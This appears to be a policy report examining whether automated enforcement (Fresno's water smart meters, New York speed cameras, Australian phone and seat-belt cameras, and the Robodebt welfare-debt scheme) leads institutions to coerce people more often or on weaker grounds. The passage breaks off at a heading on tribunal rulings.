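# Does delegating to machines lower the threshold for institutions to use coercion?

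## What it means for the threshold for coercion to fall

Governments and companies make people do as they require by fining drivers, stopping benefits, collecting debts, arresting suspects, dismissing workers and, at the extreme, bombing enemies. Carrying out these acts has always taken people's time, and some of the acts expose the people who carry them out to danger or blame. Cameras, databases, software and drones now do part of the work. Institutions might respond by coercing more often or on weaker grounds, or they might only replace a harsh method with a milder one. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

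Coercion here means making people comply or suffer a loss through force, detention, fines, debt recovery, withdrawal of benefits or a comparable sanction. Each parking fine, for example, counts as one coercive act. Philosophers define the concept differently. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces an older tradition from Aquinas to Kant, in which the central case is a state enforcing its laws. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen counted detention and the confiscation of property as coercive acts. Robert Nozick's influential 1969 account is narrower. It requires that the coercer communicate a credible threat and that the target hold back from some action partly because of it. By this definition, a tax office that empties a bank account without warning coerces nobody. *Coercion as enforcement*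 defends the older view, which suits institutions better because a machine-made sanction often arrives without a prior threat.

Delegating to machines means giving a machine a step that people used to do, whether finding the case, deciding it or carrying out the act. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) similarly divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, using the red-light camera as an example. The camera photographs a car running a red light, software finds the registered owner from the number plate, and a printer produces the ticket for posting. An institution can also delegate much less, as when an officer uses a speed gun and delegates only the measurement.

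The threshold is how much an institution must expect to gain from a coercive act before it will carry out the act. A traffic officer who ignores drivers going 5 miles per hour over the limit but tickets those going 20 over has a threshold somewhere in between. That threshold is probably higher when the officer has to stand in the rain to write the ticket.

### The decision rule

The economics of detection and penalty owes most to Gary Becker. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he recalled running late for a student's examination in the 1960s, weighing the chance and size of a parking ticket against the price of a car park, and leaving the car on the street. His essay of 1968, *Crime and Punishment* (1974 reprint), built a model on that kind of choice. People offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, so the number of offences,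 O, falls when either the chance of conviction, π, or the punishment, f, goes up. Society's total loss is

L = D(O) + C(π, O) + b × π × f × O

D is the net harm that offences do, C is the cost of police and courts, and the last term is the harm that punishment does to society. The factor b is about zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above one for prison. (Becker wrote p where this report writes π, which uses p for something else below.) Becker expected C to fall as technology improved, and in 1968 his examples already included "computer control".

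Becker's question was how much enforcement a society should want. A humbler question is what an institution will do with a single case in front of it. In the same spirit, suppose that it acts when

p × B > c + r + a + q

The left side is the value of the case, where p is the chance that the act succeeds (the court convicts, the debtor pays, the missile hits the right person) and B is the benefit to the institution if it does. The right side is the threshold, which consists of c, the money and staff time required; r, the danger to the institution's own people; a, the political, legal and reputational damage; and q, the difficulty of getting people to carry out the act, since they may refuse, stall or want more pay.

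c includes only the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more act once the system is in place. A camera network may be expensive to build but issue each additional ticket for almost nothing. An institution can also lower c by shifting the burden of proof onto the people it acts against, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it left welfare recipients to disprove their debts. B is the benefit to the institution, which may differ from the benefit to the public, so the rule describes what institutions do without endorsing it.

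Human enforcers do seem to respond to each of the terms in this sum, though no police station calculates it. The cleanest evidence concerns staff time. In Dallas an arrest takes several hours to process, so an arrest late in a shift usually means overtime. Chalfin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Professional Motivations in the Public Sector*, found that officers make about 30% fewer arrests towards the end of a shift, even though a late arrest earns an officer an extra $180 on average, and that the arrests they do make are more likely to end in conviction. They infer that officers raise their threshold when an arrest would keep them at work late. In their model, officers who did not mind staying late would make 70% more arrests, with a conviction rate 7% lower. If that is a proportional fall, the added arrests would lead to conviction about 83% as often as the existing ones, so they would be somewhat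 weaker cases. *Tough Shift*, an analysis of 291,352 traffic citations in Phoenix, reports a similar pattern, with citations dropping by about 25% near the end of a shift and each stop yielding more violations.

Danger works in the same direction. *The Impact of Fear on Police Behavior and Public Safety* (Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst, 2023) found that after someone kills a police officer, the officer's colleagues make about 10% fewer arrests for one to two months. Most of the missing arrests are for minor offences, but only because minor arrests are so common. Serious arrests fall by about the same percentage, so although this is good evidence that r affects the number of acts, it is poor evidence that a higher r screens out trivial cases in particular.

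Speeding tickets in Massachusetts illustrate political cost and benefit, because officers there can choose between a fine and a warning. Makowsky and Stratmann (2007), in *Political Economy at Any Speed*, studied two months of stops in 2001. Drivers from out of town, who can't vote for local officials and may have to travel far to contest a ticket, were fined 51% of the time, compared with 30% for locals. Revenue also mattered, since towns kept half of the money from speeding fines. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center, an American advocacy group that summarised the findings, drivers were 26% more likely to be fined in towns whose voters had rejected a tax increase. There was no such link for stops by state police. Political cost overlaps with staff time here, because the officer must attend court if an appeal reaches a judge.

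The effect of the last term, q, is visible when the people who carry out the acts are unhappy. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas 2006) compared New Jersey police forces that won pay arbitration with forces that lost. Arrest rates fell after a loss, and fell further the more the award undershot the union's demand. Police cleared 12% more crimes per head by arrest in the months after a win, according to *Police Pay and Performance* (2007), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A machine doesn't seek higher pay, and a drone can be shot down without killing a pilot. If a lost evening or a disappointing pay award moves thresholds this much, it is reasonable to expect them to move when a machine removes most of the burden. None of these studies involved a machine, so they don't show how far thresholds would move.

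### A worked example

Suppose an institution has 10,000 cases whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 60, it acts on the 4,000 cases above it, which have an average value of 80. If a machine cuts the costs and the threshold falls to 10, the institution acts on 9,000 cases, and the average value falls to 55. The 5,000 added cases average only 35, which is more informative than the overall average because that still includes the 4,000 stronger cases.

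A value of 35 can come from a weak case or a trivial one. A case with a benefit of 100 but a 35% chance of success is weak, and the act will fail about two times in three. A case that is certain to succeed but brings a benefit of only 35 is trivial. People coerced in the weak case would object that they were innocent, and those in the trivial case that the matter was too petty to justify coercion.

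Next, the threshold stays at 60 and only the number of cases the institution can see changes. If its staff come across a random 10% of cases, they see 1,000 and act on 400. If sensors reveal every case, the institution acts on 4,000, and the average value stays at 80. Coercion increases tenfold under the same threshold, so more coercion does not by itself prove that the threshold has fallen.

The count can also hide a lower threshold. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, a statistical study of police stops in New York, Yuan and Ye (2026) point out that a lower threshold need not produce more stops, because the number also depends on how many people are on the street and where police patrol. In the example, an institution with a threshold of 10 that sees 40% of cases acts 3,600 times, fewer than the 4,000 acts of a stricter institution that sees every case.

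| Threshold | Share of cases seen | Acts | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 400 | 80 |
| 60 | 100% | 4,000 | 80 |
| 10 | 100% | 9,000 | 55 |
| 10 | 40% | 3,600 | 55 |

### Three tests

For any real system, then, there are three things to find out:

1. Did the number of coercive acts rise above what it would have been without the machine?
2. Did the added cases become weaker or more trivial?
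3. Did the machine replace something harsher?

A count of coercive acts should separate expansion, meaning acts that would not have happened without the machine, from substitution, meaning acts by the machine that replace ones people would have carried out anyway. Suppose a city's officers would have written 1,000 tickets this year, but the city installs cameras that issue 5,000 and the officers write only 200. Then 800 of the camera tickets are substitution and the other 4,200 are expansion.

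Judging the quality of the added cases is harder, because records usually give one success rate for all acts together. The same problem arises in tests for police bias. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%, although the threshold is the same. The average success rate depends on the mix of cases above the threshold, so it is a poor guide to where the threshold is.

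Combining the count with the success rate gives a better test. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that if decision-makers act on a larger share of one group's cases and succeed less often, they are applying a lower threshold to that group, provided that strong cases are, roughly, about as easy to tell from weak ones in both groups. They found that this assumption holds approximately in data on lending, law students, bail and police stops. Under the same assumption, the test can compare cases from before and after an institution starts using a machine, as long as it uses the share of visible cases that lead to action and not the raw number of acts.

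Inferring a threshold from search and hit rates is shakier with machines, because a new sensor or scoring program may change how well an institution can sort its cases. In an illustration by Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Those figures would result if police searched people whose chance of carrying contraband was above 30% in the first group and 35% in the second. Thresholds of 30% and 25% would produce the same figures if it were easier to tell who was carrying contraband in the second group. In that case police would need stronger suspicion to search someone in the first group, even though they search that group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of searches. Where possible, it is better to check how many of the added cases end in a conviction, a successful appeal or a refund.

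Whether the machine replaced something harsher depends partly on the penalties, and Becker's model suggests they could become milder. A 1% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $20 fine both cost an offender $10 on average. When detection is expensive, a government saves money by catching few people and punishing them severely, which is how Becker explained the harsh sentences and low capture rates of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If detection is cheap, the government no longer has that justification and could catch nearly everyone and fine them very little. But Becker was working out what would minimise society's loss, and a town that keeps half the fine revenue has a financial reason to install cameras without lowering the fine.

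### Why before-and-after counts mislead

Comparing the number of fines or arrests in the year before a machine was introduced with the number in the year after gives only weak evidence that the threshold fell, because the number of violations may have changed on its own with the weather, the economy or the law. Institutions also tend to tighten enforcement where a problem is already bad. Makowsky and Stratmann (2008) dealt with this problem in *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*. Police are likely to be stricter where accidents are common, so a simple comparison can make tickets look useless or even harmful. To avoid this, they studied towns short of money, which write more tickets for a reason unrelated to how dangerous the roads are. Deterrence also affects the count. If a machine makes detection nearly certain, people may stop offending, so even a very aggressive system could issue few fines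 in the year after it is introduced.

A randomised trial deals with most of these problems by assigning people to the machine at random. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) used a lottery to assign households in Fresno, California, to water-use enforcement by smart meter or by human inspectors. Both groups live through the same summer and the same news, so a large difference in fines between them comes from the method. The comparison shows whether the number of acts rose, but determining whether the threshold fell still requires examining the added cases. A short trial also cannot show what officials do with the system once they are used to it.

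When researchers can't assign a change by lottery, they look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes how difficult or risky coercion is for some institutions but not others. Cho and colleagues used killings of police officers in this way. They followed 1,578 American police departments from 2000 to 2018, 82 of which had officers killed in that period, and compared the change in arrests in those cities with the change elsewhere over the same months. For example, if arrests fell by 12% in a city after a killing and by 2% in the comparison cities, the estimate would be a fall of about 10 percentage points. The method assumes that arrests in the two sets of cities would otherwise have moved together, and Cho and colleagues found no unusual change in crime or arrests before the killings. They also found no fall in arrests after accidental deaths of officers, which would leave a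 department just as short-handed, so fear is a better explanation than reduced staffing. The introduction of machines seldom provides such a clean natural experiment. A city chooses when to buy cameras, for instance, and often buys them because violations are climbing.

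## How smart water meters and traffic cameras changed the number of fines

Fines for watering a lawn or speeding past a school are among the mildest forms of coercion, but they provide unusually good evidence on what happens when detecting violations takes less work. Cities record every fine, and in Fresno, households were assigned to automated enforcement by lottery.

### From sensor to posted fine

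Speed cameras in New York City photograph cars that exceed the limit by more than 10 miles per hour, along with their number plates. A technician checks the images, and the city posts a $50 notice to the car's registered owner. The owner must pay or ask for a hearing, even if someone else was driving. *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024), a report by the city's Department of Transportation, puts operating costs from 2014 to 2023 at $473 million and capital costs at $186 million. The city issued roughly 25 million speed camera tickets in that time, so the average ticket cost it around $25.

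The marginal cost is far lower, because each additional ticket requires only a technician's glance at the photographs, postage and, occasionally, a hearing. An institution saves even more if it already owns the sensor for another purpose. Fresno had installed smart meters in all 114,508 of its single-family homes by 2013 and used them for billing and finding leaks, so it could detect illegal lawn watering with the same meters.

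Radar can't detect phone use or unfastened seat belts, so cameras that enforce these rules also need image-recognition software, which checks photographs of every passing vehicle and discards nearly all of them. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2024 the software in that Australian state made 208.4 million checks and passed 2.7 million cases to staff at the private company that runs the cameras. The company sent 137,000 of them to the state revenue office, where two officials examine each case, and the office issued 114,000 fines. The marginal cost of a fine is not quite zero, because people still looked at about 24 cases for each one, though without the software they would have had to look at about 1,800.

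### The Fresno trial

Since the mid-1990s, Fresno has allowed lawn watering on only three nights a week in summer. Five part-time inspectors enforced the rule and issued 3,113 fines in 2016. Meter data from that summer suggest that 68% of households broke the rule at least once, and that the city punished 0.4% of violations.

From July to September 2018, Browne and colleagues ran a trial with the city, with a final sample of 88,904 households in twelve groups. The largest group, with 45% of the households, kept the inspectors and the usual fines. Two smaller groups also kept the inspectors, but with fines at half or a quarter of the usual level. In the other nine groups, the city used smart meters for enforcement, and each group had a different combination of one of the three fine levels and one of three limits on hourly water use (300, 500 or 700 gallons). The city needed a limit because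 a meter measures how much water a house uses, but not whether it is used in a sprinkler or a shower. The city presumed that any household that exceeded its limit during banned hours was watering outdoors.

The city was fairly lenient with the households it caught. It penalised only the first violation in any month. Households on the ordinary schedule got a warning in their first month with a violation, a $50 fine in the second and a $100 fine in the third.

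| July to September 2018 | Inspectors, ordinary fines | Smart meters |
|---|---|---|
| Households warned | 2.0% | 36.3% |
| Households fined | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households over 300 gallons in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Fines per household per month | $0.03 | $2.38 |
| Households complaining in a given month | 0.12% | 0.92% |

The meters deterred violations, which fell by 17%, and reduced summer water use by about 3%. Households in the meter groups were still using less water in October and November, after the summer restrictions had ended. Browne and colleagues estimate that if the city had extended the meters to everyone, it would have fined about 16,000 households over the summer and collected about $807,000.

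The paper reports a 1,102% rise in complaints and disputes, although the monthly rates in its results table imply something closer to 640%. At those rates, fewer than one household in a hundred complained in any given month. That was still enough to overwhelm the utility's phone line, and the city suspended penalties for twelve days in August to work through the backlog. The number of notices explains only part of the increase, because among warned households, those in the meter groups were about 50% more likely to call than those the inspectors had caught.

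Wealthy households and heavy water users complained the most, though they cut their water use by about the same percentage as everyone else. Reducing the fines to a half or a quarter made no meaningful difference to violations, water use or complaints. A higher hourly limit reduced complaints but saved less water. People seem to have minded getting a notice more than the amount on it, though this interpretation is tentative.

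The city issued fines in only two of the three months and added them to the next month's water bill, so many households may not have noticed how large they were.

The day after the trial ended, Fresno stopped issuing fines, and it did not resume until May 2020. In April 2019 the city council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more hours of watering, raise the hourly limit to 400 gallons and forbid fines based on meter readings. Some members had compared the system to "Big Brother". Fresno went back to relying on inspectors, which is less efficient, but some legal scholars think that kind of inefficiency is worth preserving.

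On the three tests, Fresno's number of fines clearly rose, and nearly all of the added fines expanded enforcement, since inspectors would have fined only about one household in a thousand. The meters also did not replace anything harsher, because the scheduled fines were the same or lower.

It is less clear whether the added cases were worse. Some were probably weaker, because a meter records water use but not whether a sprinkler is running, which an inspector can see. Of the 1,370 calls that the utility logged as complaints or disputes, 176 were about filling or draining a pool, pond or spa, and a few dozen blamed leaks or thieves or came from people who said they had been away. The more serious objection is that many of the cases were trivial. The rule was more than twenty years old and the city had not tightened it for the trial, so in the terms of the worked example, the city saw far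 more cases under the same threshold. A rule that half of all households break in a given month is tolerable only while the city hardly ever enforces it. Once the meters could catch everyone, the council had to decide how much it mattered if sprinklers ran on the wrong night, and it relaxed the rule.

### New York's speed cameras

New York kept its machines and added more. The state first allowed speed cameras in 20 school zones, raised the number to 140 in 2014 and then to 750 in 2019. NYC DOT publishes the resulting counts:

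| Year | Active cameras | Tickets | Tickets per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 21 | 257,956 | 12,284 |
| 2018 | 218 | 945,339 | 4,336 |
| 2019 | 509 | 2,303,478 | 4,525 |
| 2021 | 1,938 | 4,358,859 | 2,249 |
| 2023 | 2,277 | 5,918,823 | 2,599 |

Between 2018 and 2023 the number of cameras grew tenfold and the number of tickets sixfold. Part of the growth in tickets required hardly any new equipment, because it came from a change in the law that let existing cameras run longer. Until August 2022 the city had to switch them off at night and at weekends. In the first three weeks of round-the-clock operation they issued 513,777 tickets, 70% more than in a similar period just before, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Sin City* (2022). In the first three months, about a million tickets came from the newly permitted hours, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Speed Camera Update*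 (2022).

Drivers then adapted, and tickets in the new hours fell by about 40% over two years. NYC DOT also reports that daily tickets per camera have dropped by 94% since 2014, but that figure overstates the decline. The first cameras operated only around school hours, so the early daily average leaves out nights, weekends and holidays. Tickets per camera per year fell by 79%. The city also chooses sites by speed and crash history, so later cameras may well be on streets with less speeding. Some drivers hid their plates instead of slowing down. In 2023 the city rejected 45% of the events its cameras recorded, and about two-thirds of those rejections were because plates were covered, fake or missing.

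The legal threshold did not change, and drivers had to be at least 11 miles per hour over the limit in both 2014 and 2023. In 2023, 97% of tickets went to cars between 11 and 20 over. For these drivers, the threshold has probably fallen in practice, because a police officer can let someone off with a warning, as officers in Massachusetts usually did with local drivers, whereas a camera programme with a fixed cut-off fines everyone above it whose plate is legible.

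It is hard to say how many of the tickets are wrong. Owners contested about 3% of them in 2023, and judges found for the owner in 14% of the hearings. Owners who contest presumably have the best arguments, so 14% is probably too high an error rate for all tickets. But many people with a good case will pay $50 to avoid a hearing, so the number of mistakes is probably higher than the roughly 19,000 successful challenges.

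### Crashes, injuries and deaths

The main argument for speed cameras is that speeding kills many people. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), speed-related crashes killed 11,288 people in the United States in 2024, or 29% of all road deaths. A $50 fine is a small penalty if it helps prevent such deaths.

The best recent evidence suggests that speed cameras reduce crashes. New York installed its cameras gradually, so Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck (2025), in *Can speed cameras make streets safer?*, could use records of 700,000 collisions to compare changes in crashes at sites with cameras and at sites without them. Collisions fell by an average of 5% a month after a camera was installed, and injuries by 2.5%, which compounds to falls of 30% and 16% over seven months. The records cover only crashes reported to the police, and the cameras stand only in school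 zones, as Rutgers School of Criminal Justice's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* acknowledges.

Other studies also found reductions, though smaller ones. A second New York study found 14% fewer crashes, according to NYU Tandon's *Crash course*, and *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* reports an average reduction of up to 15% at camera sites. IIHS's *Speed safety cameras* (2025) describes a programme in Montgomery County, Maryland, that moved cameras along roads so that drivers could not learn where to brake. The programme made a fatal or incapacitating injury 39% less likely on those roads and 27% less likely on similar roads nearby.

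Deaths alone are harder to study because they are rarer. Route Fifty's *Round-the-clock speed cameras improve safety in a city that never sleeps* (2023) reported that road deaths fell by 25% during the hours when New York's cameras had previously been off. But only 66 fatal crashes happened near fixed cameras in those hours in 2021, so a 25% fall would mean about 16 fewer crashes, which could partly be luck.

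The evidence that red-light cameras improve safety is weaker. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, studied Houston, which switched off its cameras after a 2010 referendum. They found that the cameras had changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence that they had reduced the total number of accidents or injuries. A driver who fears a ticket may brake hard at a yellow light, and the car behind may not stop in time. This matters for New York, which won permission to expand its red-light cameras from 150 intersections to 600.

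Critics of speed cameras often cite total traffic deaths, which reveal little about the cameras' effect without a comparison group. *Radar love*, from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that traffic deaths in Washington, D.C., reached a 16-year high in 2023 despite the city's cameras. In New York, where a comparison is available, injuries and deaths fell by 3% between 2021 and 2023 on streets where the city installed cameras in 2022, while they rose by 11% on stretches of the same streets without cameras.

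### Whether cameras replace police stops

The other major argument for cameras is that they spare people an encounter with an armed officer. A notice sent by post can't turn into a search, an arrest or a shooting. The penalty is also milder. In New York, a speeding ticket from a police officer costs $90 to $600 for a first offence, plus an $88 surcharge, and puts points on the driver's licence, while a camera ticket costs $50 and carries no points. If cameras replaced police stops one for one, they would clearly be a gentler substitute.

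New York's speed cameras seem mostly to have added to police speeding tickets rather than replaced them. Police wrote nearly 118,000 speeding tickets in 2014, according to Insurance Journal's *Speed Camera Tickets Bring Nearly $17M in Revenue for NYC* (2015). Police speeding tickets later fell by 39% from their 2019 level. If the 2019 level was close to that of 2014, the fall was about 46,000 tickets a year, while annual camera tickets rose by 3.6 million between 2019 and 2023. Even if the cameras caused the whole decline, police wrote only about one fewer ticket for roughly every 80 that the cameras added. The pandemic is at least as likely an explanation for the decline.

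Cameras may also have given the police a new reason to stop people. *Obstructed Justice*, a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against surveillance, found that New York police stops for obscured number plates have risen steeply since 2016, and that officers concentrated them in precincts where most residents are not white. Drivers cover their plates largely to avoid cameras and tolls, so some of these stops are probably a side effect of automated enforcement. The Fines and Fees Justice Center sees "little evidence" that cameras limit violent encounters during minor traffic stops (Streetsblog USA, *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue?*, 2024).

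This result is weaker than advocates of cameras would like, but it doesn't refute them. New York added cameras to enforcement by officers, but a city with cameras could stop sending officers after ordinary speeders. Avoiding even a few shootings might outweigh a great many $50 fines.

A camera network also makes it easier to watch people for other purposes. New York law requires a warrant or subpoena to use speed-camera footage for anything except speeding cases. Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues, writing in Vital City, want the city to go further by deleting the data frequently, banning facial recognition and keeping police databases separate. NYC DOT, however, has suggested sharing photographs with toll agencies to catch drivers with fake plates. This is reasonable given the scale of the fraud, but it also shows how a system built for one offence can be extended to others.

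### Phones and seat belts

Until recently, a police officer had to see into a car to catch the driver using a phone. Australian states now use cameras for this, and automated systems issue most of the country's road fines, according to WhichCar (2026). In Victoria, the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025, and police issued 188,493 fines, or about one for every 167 vehicles.

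Western Australia began fining drivers in October 2025, after eight months in which it sent only warnings. WhichCar reported that offences fell by 40% during the warning period, so much of the deterrence came before anyone had to pay. In the first month of fines, the state still issued 12,288 for phones, 10,285 for seat belts and 9,282 for speeding, according to the Road Safety Commission's *More safety cameras to come as part of $80 million investment*. By April 2026 it had issued 184,000 fines from eight cameras.

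Some of the seat-belt cases look trivial. One family received a notice because an 11-year-old had slipped an arm out of her belt two hours into a drive home from holiday (Australian Broadcasting Corporation, quoted in disassociated, *AI powered traffic cameras enforce road laws with an iron fist*, 2026). Within six months the state had withdrawn about 2,000 seat-belt fines worth A$1.1 million (Ho, *About 2,000 fines withdrawn since AI road safety cameras introduced in WA*, 2026). The road safety minister called the number relatively small and the sign of a "good system". It is about 4% of the more than 53,000 seat-belt fines issued. That share is less reassuring if many other families had similar grounds for withdrawal but paid.

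These states have not used cheap detection to make penalties milder, though Becker's model would allow it. Drivers in Queensland face both a high chance of being caught using a phone at the wheel and a heavy fine for it. The state raised the fine to A$1,209 in July 2025, and the offence also carries four demerit points, according to CarExpert's *Privacy concerns raised over unfair AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines*.

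The safety benefit of these newer cameras is still unknown. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) found that human review of the images was working as intended, but that the responsible department had not measured whether the cameras reduced deaths or injuries and had no method for measuring it. Total road deaths in the state rose from 266 to 295 over two years, though the increase may have had nothing to do with phones. The share of road users whom the cameras caught breaking the rules fell from 0.69% to 0.47% in two years, but the department had expected it to halve every year, to about 0.17%. In surveys, about half of drivers and passengers still admitted to using a phone. An independent evaluation found that a camera fine does less to change an offender's behaviour than a fine from a police officer or a court appearance.

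### Revenue and who pays

Victoria's department forecast revenue more accurately than safety. Its business case predicted A$81 million in fines by June 2025, and the auditors estimate that it collected about A$89 million. Fines are much easier to count than crashes that didn't happen, and the department's latest plan no longer lists revenue among the benefits, so the better revenue forecast doesn't show that revenue was the real purpose. According to a television report on Dailymotion, fines in Western Australia were expected to increase by A$440 million over four years, largely because of the new cameras. The state spends all of the money on road safety, which limits the temptation to spend it elsewhere, but the road safety budget still depends on people breaking the law.

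New York's cameras brought in $1.06 billion from 2014 to 2023, about $400 million more than they cost. NYC DOT argues that nobody has an incentive to write extra tickets, since the camera vendors don't get a share and the money goes into the city's general fund. But the city still has an incentive, because it can spend the general fund on whatever it likes. In Vital City, Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues make a stronger argument. They point out that each new camera issues many tickets in its first month and far fewer afterward, which would make cameras a poor choice for a city that only wanted revenue. But such a city could keep adding cameras, and total tickets in New York did keep rising. A better test would be to check whether cities install more cameras when they are short of money, as Makowsky and Stratmann did for tickets written by police officers.

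Half of New York's camera tickets in 2023 went to vehicles registered outside the city. Within the city, most tickets go to areas where many people own cars, and car owners are richer than average. In the Bronx, 79% of households with incomes above $200,000 have a car, compared with 19% of those with incomes of $25,000 or less. NYC DOT also found no correlation between the number of cameras in a neighbourhood and the share of its residents who are not white. So the poor probably pay less than their share of the total. But a flat $50 fine hurts a poor driver far more than a rich one, which is why Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues favour fines that vary with income.

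The flat $50 fine also does little to deter the most dangerous drivers. About 74% of the vehicles ticketed in 2023 received only one or two tickets, but nearly 12,000 received more than 20. Vehicles with that many tickets are five times as likely to be in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone, yet their owners seem willing to pay the fines. The city wants to fit these vehicles with devices that prevent speeding, which would be a more intrusive form of coercion than a fine but affect far fewer people.

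New York's programme has fared much better politically than Fresno's. The state has extended it through 2030, according to New York City's *Vision Zero*, and NYU Tandon's *Automated traffic enforcement is more popular than you think* reports that most Americans in surveys support traffic cameras. One likely reason is that people more easily see why cars should slow down near a school than why they should water a lawn on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Another is that half of New York's tickets go to vehicles from outside the city, whose owners mostly can't vote there. Fresno could use its meters to fine only its own residents, and the wealthy ones were the most likely to call and complain.

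## Automated welfare debts and benefit sanctions

Fresno's meters usually measured a household's water use correctly. Governments have also automated decisions using records that could not show whether anyone had broken a rule, and the people affected had far less money to lose. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The main account is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), from a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to give evidence.

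### From tax record to debt collector

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's payment on what they actually earned in it. Employers gave the tax office only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The Royal Commission describes how the government turned those totals into debts:

1. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the tax office's figure for each recipient with the income that the recipient had declared.
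2. If the figures did not match, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, software spread the income evenly over the period that the employer had given. For a full year, that meant 26 fortnights.
4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, the software counted an overpayment. The total became a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
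5. The department deducted the money from current benefits or told former recipients to arrange repayments. If they did not respond, it could use debt collectors and seize their tax refunds.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. She correctly declares that she has no earnings while on benefits, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. Under a simplified rule that pays A$500 a fortnight and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, earnings of A$1,000 would have entitled her to only A$50 a fortnight. The software would calculate an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, and the 10% penalty would bring the debt to A$6,435.

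Averaging works only for people with a steady income. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it would have the same annual tax record as the woman in the example, so the record alone isn't enough to tell a cheat from an honest person who worked for half the year.

The department had good reason to know this before it started. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. That figure includes differences of any size, so it does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

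### How the burden of proof moved

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but a mismatch used to only start an inquiry. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies that were most likely to involve overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Officers seldom averaged income, and usually did so only when the recipient agreed that the average fairly reflected their earnings.

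Under Robodebt, officers no longer made these checks before the department claimed a debt. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. Some employers had gone out of business, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

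This shifted the burden of proof to the recipient, and the department treated silence as confirmation of the debt. Many people did not reply, partly because the department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Replying could also lead to a debt. Many people confirmed their employer's annual figure because it was correct, without knowing that the department would then average it. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging.

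### Counting the people and the money

In September 2016, after a limited release to around 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the department aimed to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as it usually made in a year.

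Published totals for the scheme differ because they measure different things. The most useful figures come from the Royal Commission and from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia judgment approving compensation.

| Total | People | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1.763 billion | 433,000 | Debts the government unlawfully claimed, paid or not | Federal Court |
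| A$751 million | 381,000 | Money the government recovered | Federal Court |
| A$746 million | 381,000 | Money the government agreed to refund | Royal Commission |
| A$1.751 billion | – | Debts the government wrote off | Royal Commission |

The A$1.751 billion probably includes debts that people had already paid, so adding it to the refunds would count some of the money twice. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably a broader count that includes people who received a letter but never had a debt calculated by averaging their income.

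About 88% of the people with unlawful debts paid at least part of them. For a debt notice, p in the decision rule is the chance that the person pays, whether or not the debt is real. Moving the burden of proof therefore helped the department by saving the staff time needed to check a case and by making people pay debts they might have defeated if the department had needed evidence. An agency that judged the scheme by its collection rate would have thought it was working well.

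The savings were much smaller than the government had expected. Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle inquiries. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the costs to government agencies at A$971 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government, after several class actions, at more than A$2.4 billion. An institution's threshold for using coercion depends on the costs it expects, and the department had expected that recipients would not need to speak to anyone.

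### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

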